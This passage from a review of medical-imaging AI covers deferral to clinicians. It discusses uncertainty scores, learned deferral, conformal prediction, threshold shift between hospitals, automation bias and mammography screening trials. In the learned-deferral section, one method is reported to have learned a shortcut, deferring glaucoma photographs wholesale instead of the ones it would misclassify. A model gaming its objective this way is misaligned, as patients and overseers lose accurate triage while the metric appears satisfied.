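The AUROC here measures how well the network separates patients with a finding from those without it. Rejecting a quarter of the cases raised the average AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 8%, although the relative increase between these averages is about 6%. Part of any such gain comes from rejecting cases that would also be hard for another classifier, so the useful comparison is with a different way of choosing which cases to reject.

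Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020) made one such comparison, on fluid around the lungs, in *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*. They rejected the X-rays to which an ordinary classifier gave a probability near 0.5, and concluded that probability alone does not work for rejection. But the test put probability at a disadvantage. The probabilities came from a different network than *u* did, and a band around 0.5 is the wrong range to reject if the best decision boundary lies elsewhere, as it often does for uncommon findings. They did not rank cases by the evidential network's own confidence, which for two classes would probably have given a similar order to *u*.

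The 2020 paper also applied the rule to other scans. For ultrasound images of the left and right kidney, rejecting 20% of the images raised the AUROC from 0.972 to 0.991. For small brain metastases on MRI, it rose from 0.88 to 0.925 with half the images rejected and to 0.96 with 80% rejected. At 80% rejection, a radiologist would still read four out of five images. The test covered only 16 patients.

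The evidence links *u* to wrong labels but does not show how often a radiologist errs on an uncertain image, although both papers report that *u* is higher where human readers make mistakes. A committee of four radiologists reread 689 X-rays from a public collection whose original labels came from software that extracts findings from written reports. For fluid around the lungs, *u* averaged 0.16 where the committee kept the original label and 0.41 where it changed it. Some changed labels were on subtle or poor images, which a reader may well have misjudged. The committee thought others were on easy images where the software had misread the report. The link between *u* and wrong labels may be partly indirect, since radiologists probably describe faint findings more cautiously, and the software may parse cautious wording less reliably.

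Ghesu and colleagues also applied a threshold to the training images, dropping the most uncertain 15%. After they retrained the model, the AUROC on the 689 X-rays rose from 0.89 to 0.93. This filtering removes mislabeled images, but it could also remove the atypical cases that matter most for training a classifier.

### Softmax, dropout and evidential models on blood smears

The 2026 blood-smear study by Hasan and colleagues makes a fairer comparison because all its networks had the same design and training images. It tested evidential networks with and without the penalty on wrong evidence, a softmax network, and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes. Each was trained five times and classified the same 3,242 outside images, both intact and under 12 corruptions.

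On intact images, the softmax network was best on every measure. Its AURC was 0.000002, against 0.000004 for the evidential network with the penalty and 0.000006 for dropout. These differences are tiny because all the networks were almost always right. The methods differed more on damaged images.

| Damage | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, evidential | Error AUROC, softmax | Error AUROC, dropout | Error AUROC, evidential |
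|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 98.9% | 98.7% | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Brightness | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.945 | 0.931 | 0.936 |
| Stain | 69.1% | 68.5% | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.766 |
| Noise | 43.2% | 51.3% | 0.783 | 0.734 | 0.830 |

The evidential figures are for the network with the penalty. It ranked errors best under noise, but it misclassified almost half of the noisy images, and a hospital should reject such images before they reach any classifier.

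None of the 390 comparisons, which covered six pairs of methods, 13 conditions and five measures, was significant, and with five runs none could have been. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test measures how surprising one method's consistent advantage would be if the two were equally good. In that case, each of the five runs is as likely to favour one method as the other, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. All five runs favour the same method in two of these patterns, so the exact two-sided p-value is at least 2/32 = 0.0625. Hasan and colleagues state this limit. They also corrected for the number of tests, which requires a smallest p-value of about 0.05/390, and it would take 14 runs per method to make that possible. The lack of significant differences is therefore no evidence that the methods are equally good.

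A threshold set on the validation images would probably defer more new patients than planned. The training collection has 3,562 images from 89 people but no record of which image belongs to whom, so Hasan and colleagues split it by image. With an average of 40 images per person, a random split almost certainly put most patients in both the training and validation sets. The validation images therefore look easier to the model than images from new patients will. The training and test collections also both come from Tehran.

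Their results show that a value of θ is of little use outside the network it was chosen for. The evidential network with the penalty classified 99.9% of intact images correctly, but its average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.149. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so nearly all of that gap must come from underconfidence, with confidence averaging about 85%. With four classes and most of the evidence on one of them, this puts a typical *u* near 0.2. The UIOS threshold of 0.1158 would therefore defer most of these images, even though almost all were correctly diagnosed.

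Hasan and colleagues did not test deferral by *u*. They based their risk–coverage curves on confidence, used *u* only to measure the AUROC for detecting errors, and set no threshold.

### When the threshold moves to another hospital

A new camera changes the features that a network extracts, and so the amount of evidence. The patients also change, and both changes can shift the coverage and selective risk that a fixed θ produces. With the same θ, UIOS flagged images of trained conditions more than twice as often in an outside collection as in photographs from its own clinics.

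The shift can be much larger. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to judge whether a lump in the thyroid is malignant. Their rule sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if the predicted probability of cancer is intermediate. On images from the collection they trained on, the rule sent 31% to a radiologist, and the system advised against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules. With the same networks and thresholds, radiologists would have had to review 84% of 614 images from another collection. That collection had a different type of nodule annotation, so part of the increase may come from how the researchers cropped the images.

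A rule that defers 84% of cases is useless but fairly safe. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) reports a worse outcome for a nine-class fundus classifier, using a softmax confidence cut-off that gave 95% accuracy on validation photographs.

| Photographs | Coverage | Accuracy on the cases decided |
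|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 88% | 94.7% |
| The outside collection also used for UIOS | 67% | 85.0% |
| RFMiD, a public multi-disease collection | 59% | 66.5% |

On RFMiD, the classifier deferred 41% of the photographs and misclassified a third of the rest. The rise in deferrals was a warning that something had changed, but deferral did not prevent these errors.

A model's ranking of cases can hold up better on images from a new source than its threshold does. Sourav and colleagues also set a threshold for glaucoma that gave 90% specificity on validation photographs, meaning that 90% of healthy eyes were classified as healthy. On photographs from another source, specificity fell to 26%, although the AUROC was still 0.885. If the threshold had been reset on the new photographs to restore 90% specificity, the classifier would have found 70% of the glaucoma cases.

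Of these thresholds, only the one in UIOS was on an evidential score, but the remedy is the same for any score. A hospital has to set θ on its own labelled images and check it on others. If the classifier makes no errors on *n* decided cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true error rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the selective risk is below 1% takes about 300 decided cases with no errors.

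### Training the network to defer

Instead of thresholding a score, developers can train deferral directly. In learned deferral the network has an extra output that means "send this case to a clinician". Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two such methods with five uncertainty scores. In the one-stage method, the loss for an image with label *y* is

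$$L = -\alpha \ln p_y - (1-\alpha)\ln(p_y + p_{\text{defer}})$$

When α is 1, only the right diagnosis lowers the loss, so training does not encourage deferral. When α is near 0, deferring lowers the loss almost as much as the right diagnosis does. Suppose the network assigns a glaucoma photograph probabilities of 0.3 for glaucoma, 0.2 for healthy and 0.5 for deferral. The loss is 1.20 when α is 1, 0.71 when α is 0.5 and 0.22 when α is 0. The two-stage method first trains an ensemble, then trains a small network that uses the ensemble's outputs to choose between a diagnosis and deferral. Changing the clinicians' workload requires retraining, whereas a threshold on a score can be changed at any time.

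Wundram and Baumgartner used the 101,442 fundus photographs of the AIROGS challenge and held out a tenth for testing. The five uncertainty scores came from softmax, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network that learns a distribution for each weight, and SWAG, which samples networks from the region of weights that training passes through. For each share of deferred images, Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy on the remaining images, which is the average of the accuracies on glaucoma and healthy eyes.

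Both learned methods at first deferred images they would have misclassified, but their accuracy on the remaining images fell once deferral passed about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Small changes to the cost setting also caused large jumps in the number of deferrals. The two-stage method had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred glaucoma photographs, whether or not it could classify them. Before any deferral it recognised 44% of glaucoma cases, which would be 132 out of 300 photographs. Deferring 120 of those 132 would leave 12 correct out of 180, reducing accuracy on glaucoma to 7%.

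The measure may be too harsh here, because those 120 patients would see a clinician, which is what a screening service wants for people with glaucoma. But the 168 whom the network classifies as healthy would still go home without seeing one.

As more images were deferred, accuracy rose, as it should, for softmax confidence, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout. The scores were hard to threshold because most were close to zero, so a small change in the cut-off could defer every image. For the Bayesian network, the useful differences between scores were in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

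The learned methods became even less reliable when blur or noise was added to the photographs. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network kept improving with deferral. The last test used Chákṣu, a set of fundus photographs from a camera not in the training data. None of the seven models classified these acceptably, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not measure deferral. If a classifier is wrong on almost every image, a deferral rule can help only by deferring almost all of them.

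The comparison included no evidential network, so it is unknown whether *u* would have ranked with SWAG or with dropout. The results reported for the evidential classifier built for the same challenge do not answer this question, because they cover how well *u* found ungradable photographs but not how accurate the remaining diagnoses were.

Learned deferral can also work on top of a trained classifier. Maganti and Gowda left their networks unchanged and trained a small model on validation errors to predict where the output would be wrong. With a review budget of 20%, this model caught more errors than the raw uncertainty score in 16 of 18 combinations. For one polyp network with dropout, the share of errors caught rose from 58% to 87%. The gains were largest where the uncertainty score was weak. These figures are for pixels in an outline and assume that reviewers correct whatever they receive.

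### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier. The developers compute a score, such as one minus the probability of the correct class, for each of *n* labelled calibration images that the classifier did not train on. For a target of 90%, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.

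With 99 calibration images that is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.72. The set for a new photograph then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.28. For the three example photographs with known evidence, the results are:

| Photograph | Class probabilities | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.83, 0.09, 0.09 | Glaucoma |
| Conflicting | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | Glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy |
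| Low-evidence | 0.36, 0.33, 0.30 | All three |

A clinic could defer every photograph whose set has more than one diagnosis. This rule would catch the conflicting photograph, which a threshold on *u* alone would miss.

At least 90% of sets are guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis if the new images and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. For example, images are exchangeable when they are all drawn at random from the same patients and cameras. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces large sets.

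The guarantee is an average over all images, so the error rate can be higher among those the classifier decides alone. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs get a set with all three diagnoses and 500 get a single one. The larger sets always include the correct diagnosis, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 500 photographs with a single diagnosis. The selective risk would then be 20%, even though the guarantee still holds.

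The guarantee also doesn't cover diseases missing from training. No prediction set can contain the correct diagnosis for such a disease, and if the model confidently misdiagnoses an unfamiliar photograph, the set contains only that wrong diagnosis.

A change of hospital breaks exchangeability. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) used 366 photographs from one Indian collection to calibrate softmax classifiers that grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. The target was for 90% of prediction sets to contain the correct grade. With the simplest score, the smallest of the three networks reached 90.5% on test photographs from the same collection but only 65.7% on 455 photographs from another Indian clinic. Coverage there was lowest for severe disease, at 30.2%. Patients with severe disease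 need treatment soon, and severe cases made up 18% of the other clinic's photographs, compared with 5% of the training photographs.

Requiring each set to contain only consecutive grades, such as 2 and 3, raised the figure for severe disease to 71.0%. The average set grew from 1.39 grades to 1.87, so deferring every case whose set has more than one grade would send more patients to clinicians.

*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) notes that conformal guarantees do not carry over automatically to shifted data, and its method starts from labelled images that match the intended use. A threshold on *u* does not carry over automatically either. Recalibrating on local images restores the conformal guarantee for patients like those in the local sample, until the camera or the patients change again.

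## What happens after a case is deferred to a clinician

A risk–coverage curve counts errors only on the cases that the model decides. To estimate a whole clinic's accuracy from the curve, researchers have to make an assumption about the clinician, usually that the clinician diagnoses every deferred case correctly. Maganti and Gowda make this assumption and describe their count of errors caught as a proxy, not a study of real readers.

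Much of the benefit of deferral can depend on how accurately clinicians decide the deferred cases. In the clinic with 1,000 ordinary photographs, the retinal classifier UIOS decided 864 with about 11 errors and deferred 136. Suppose that clinicians reading all 1,000 would make 50 errors, 34 of them on the deferred photographs because those are harder. If the clinicians decided every deferred photograph correctly, the clinic would make about 11 errors in total. If they made their usual 34 errors, the total would be about 45, only five fewer than without the model. If knowing that the model had abstained made them slightly less accurate, and they made 41 errors on the deferred photographs, the total would be about 52, two more than without the model.

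### Telling clinicians that the model abstained

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians act the same when a model abstains as when there is no model. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, mostly hospital physicians, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients and including a chest X-ray. In each case, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was present, and chose treatments.

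Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except where the researchers withheld one and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions. About nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table compares the clinicians' decisions in those 28 instances.

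| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed wrongly | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Without AI, the clinicians missed 39% of the conditions that were present. They missed 44% when they saw the model's predictions and 46% when the model abstained, but neither increase was statistically significant. The share of needed treatments they missed rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw those predictions.

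After an abstention, the share of present conditions that clinicians missed rose by seven percentage points, and the share of absent conditions that they wrongly diagnosed fell by seven. Their accuracy barely changed, so they seem to have become more inclined to answer "no" rather than worse at telling present conditions from absent ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. All the clinicians in that group had first had to confirm that an abstention does not indicate whether a condition is present.

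The effect may depend on experience with such tools. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used them in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The result may not fully apply to an image classifier with a threshold on *u*. The model in this study abstained on one condition while still showing scores for others, whereas UIOS would withhold its whole diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study in which people saw either all of a model's output or none, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues also always showed the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for part of the change. A real threshold also withholds many correct predictions, which their study mostly avoided.

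### Which patients get deferred

Without AI, the clinicians in that study were also less accurate on the withheld conditions, choosing the right treatment for 62% of the conditions that the model got wrong and 76% of the rest. Models and people find some of the same cases hard, so a clinician's average accuracy overstates how accurate they will be on deferred cases. An evidential score probably selects hard cases too, since UIOS flagged nearly half of the early and ambiguous photographs but only a tenth of the ordinary ones. A second opinion doesn't help with an unusable photograph, so the patient needs a new one taken.

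Sick patients may be deferred more often than healthy ones, depending on the score. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports how a commercial system scored 13,896 mammograms from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning the highest risk of cancer. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. The system gave a 10 to 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 9% of the normal mammograms. A clinic that sent every 10 for extra reading would therefore include nearly all of the cancers found at screening, but only 40% of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

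A confidence threshold can fail to send cases to a clinician when it should. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, whether 3,888 brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The models also reported how confident they were. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour, no threshold kept any model's error rate at 5% or below. On healthy volunteers, one model stayed within 5% without deferring any slices, but it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from the patients. A hospital that set the threshold using mostly healthy people would see no reason to defer.

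In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that the recall rate of Google's mammography system differed between sites and scanners. They ran the system silently at two London screening services, with a threshold set on older data. In the first weeks it marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, meaning further tests, while the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. A new threshold lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. In their separate study of 115,973 stored mammograms, the recall rate was 10.9% on a newer scanner model and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer.

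In the stored mammograms, Kelly and colleagues found no notable gap between the system and the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, though the system somewhat overcalled Asian women and women in their fifties. Several groups contained few cancers, which limits the comparison. The study compared rates of recall and detection, not deferral. An evidential classifier for skin lesions could defer patients with darker skin more often, and its overall deferral rate would not show this.

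### When the model answers and is wrong

When the model does not defer a case, clinicians may still see its diagnosis. Some of these diagnoses will be wrong, and clinicians often follow wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

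Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

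AI advice can also change how a clinician manages a patient even when the clinician reads the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they still assigned the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

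The harm from clinicians adopting wrong predictions depends on how often the model is wrong. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120. In 12 readings, a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and lost accuracy, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those with a wrong prediction. Radiologists can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when a wrong first read came from AI rather than a person.

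Deferral should reduce this kind of harm because it hides some wrong predictions from clinicians. But a clinician who knows that the system defers doubtful cases may check the rest less carefully. The cases most at risk are then those with a low *u* and a wrong diagnosis, such as the seven patients with an untrained disease whom UIOS missed in the example clinic.

### Decision referral in German breast screening

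Deferral has come closest to practice in breast screening, where it uses a cancer score instead of an evidential one. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a rule called decision referral. A network gives each mammogram a malignancy score between 0 and 1. The system calls the mammogram normal if the score is below a lower threshold and suspicious if it is above an upper one. It sends the rest to a radiologist without a prediction. The distance from the two thresholds serves as the measure of certainty.

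One study simulated a deferral rule on stored German mammograms. Among 82,851 mammograms from two sites that had not supplied training data, a single radiologist had found 87.2% of the cancers and correctly passed 93.4% of the normal mammograms. When the network decided some cases and deferred the rest to the radiologist, these figures rose to 89.8% and 94.3%, and the network could have handled 63% of the normal mammograms by itself. When the network decided every case, it did worse than the radiologist on both measures.

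The simulation reused each radiologist's original decision for the referred cases, so it could not show any effect of the referral itself, as Leibig and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that cancer was about as common among the referred mammograms as in the whole population. This is plausible with two thresholds, because the rule removes both the most suspicious and the most normal mammograms. Their data excluded interval cancers.

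*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the approach in practice at 12 German sites, which used Vara MG, a commercial product certified for sale in Europe. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women. Radiologists read every mammogram and chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software tagged mammograms with a low score as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist judged one with a very high score to be normal.

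After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group. Radiologists rejected roughly half of the alerts they saw.

Mammograms tagged as normal are closer to the cases a deferral rule would decide without a clinician. Radiologists with the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where the software computed the tag but hid it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have made radiologists less thorough, but the counts are small, and radiologists tended to use the AI for examinations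 that were more likely to be normal anyway. PRAIM reported recalls and cancers found at screening, but not interval cancers, which would show whether radiologists had missed cancers in tagged mammograms.

### The randomised MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial measured interval cancers in 105,934 women, randomised between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Its final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

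The routing score in MASAI was again an estimate of cancer risk. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that the product Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. Radiologists read every mammogram, so MASAI tested how to allocate readings rather than whether a model can decide cases itself.

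| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Because the AI both routed the mammograms and helped to read them, the trial could not separate how much of the gain in sensitivity came from the routing.

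### Learning when the clinician is more reliable

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that does not assume the clinician is right. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses its confidence score, which runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certain disease). From past cases with known outcomes, it estimates how often the model and the clinician were right at each score, and it defers cases at scores where the clinician was right more often.

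Suppose that among past cases with scores near 0.4, the model was right in 80 of 100 and clinicians in 90. CoDoC would defer a new case with that score. If the model was right in 99 of 100 cases near 0.02 and clinicians in 97, the model would decide. A setting controls how much weight a missed cancer gets relative to a false alarm. Only 243 of the 12,169 mammograms used to fit the rule were cancer cases, so the method smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores to keep a few odd cases from moving the deferral boundaries.

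On stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC with deferral to the usual two readers had a specificity of 96.9%, against 96.1% for the readers alone, without lowering sensitivity. It cut human reads by about two-thirds. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but this rise in specificity corresponds to a fall of about a fifth. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems. Dvijotham and colleagues show that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the other two, because a score can help only if it identifies the cases where the clinician does better.

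CoDoC allows for clinicians' errors on deferred cases, but it estimates those errors from records of routine work, where nobody had told the clinician that a model had abstained. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the research as theoretical and not conducted in real clinical settings, so that work did not measure patient outcomes with CoDoC. The same fitting method would work with *u* in place of the confidence score if a hospital had enough past cases with both a clinician's reading and a confirmed diagnosis.

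### Regulation and prospective testing

The EU AI Act treats AI in medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that can affect it. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date.

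The US Food and Drug Administration's rule for software that flags radiology images for earlier reading requires the labelling to describe situations where the device may fail, such as poor image quality. Neither that rule nor the two articles of the Act requires an uncertainty score for each image. A deferral score is meant to identify the poor images, whereas a general warning leaves the clinician to notice them.

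Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that awareness may not be enough, since their clinicians had confirmed what an abstention meant and still missed more treatments. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals should maintain clinicians' diagnostic skills and design the workflow to keep them active in the decision. It also points out that the Act does not settle how responsibility divides between the clinician and the system, a question that would arise if the clinician missed a deferred patient's disease.

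Evidential scores are at an earlier stage than the mammography systems. Researchers tested the evidential classifiers for fundus photographs, chest X-rays, retinal scans, blood smears and skin lesions on stored images, not in prospective trials. Vara MG and Transpara, the commercial mammography products used in PRAIM and MASAI, route cases by cancer risk.

A hospital could begin by running an evidential classifier silently on incoming patients, as Kelly and colleagues did. This would show how many patients the classifier would defer at a given threshold, and whether the threshold needs resetting, without affecting anyone's care. It would not show how clinicians respond to deferred cases. To learn that, researchers would have to randomise patients or clinicians, as the MASAI trial randomised women, and follow up the deferred patients long enough to count the diseases that clinicians missed.
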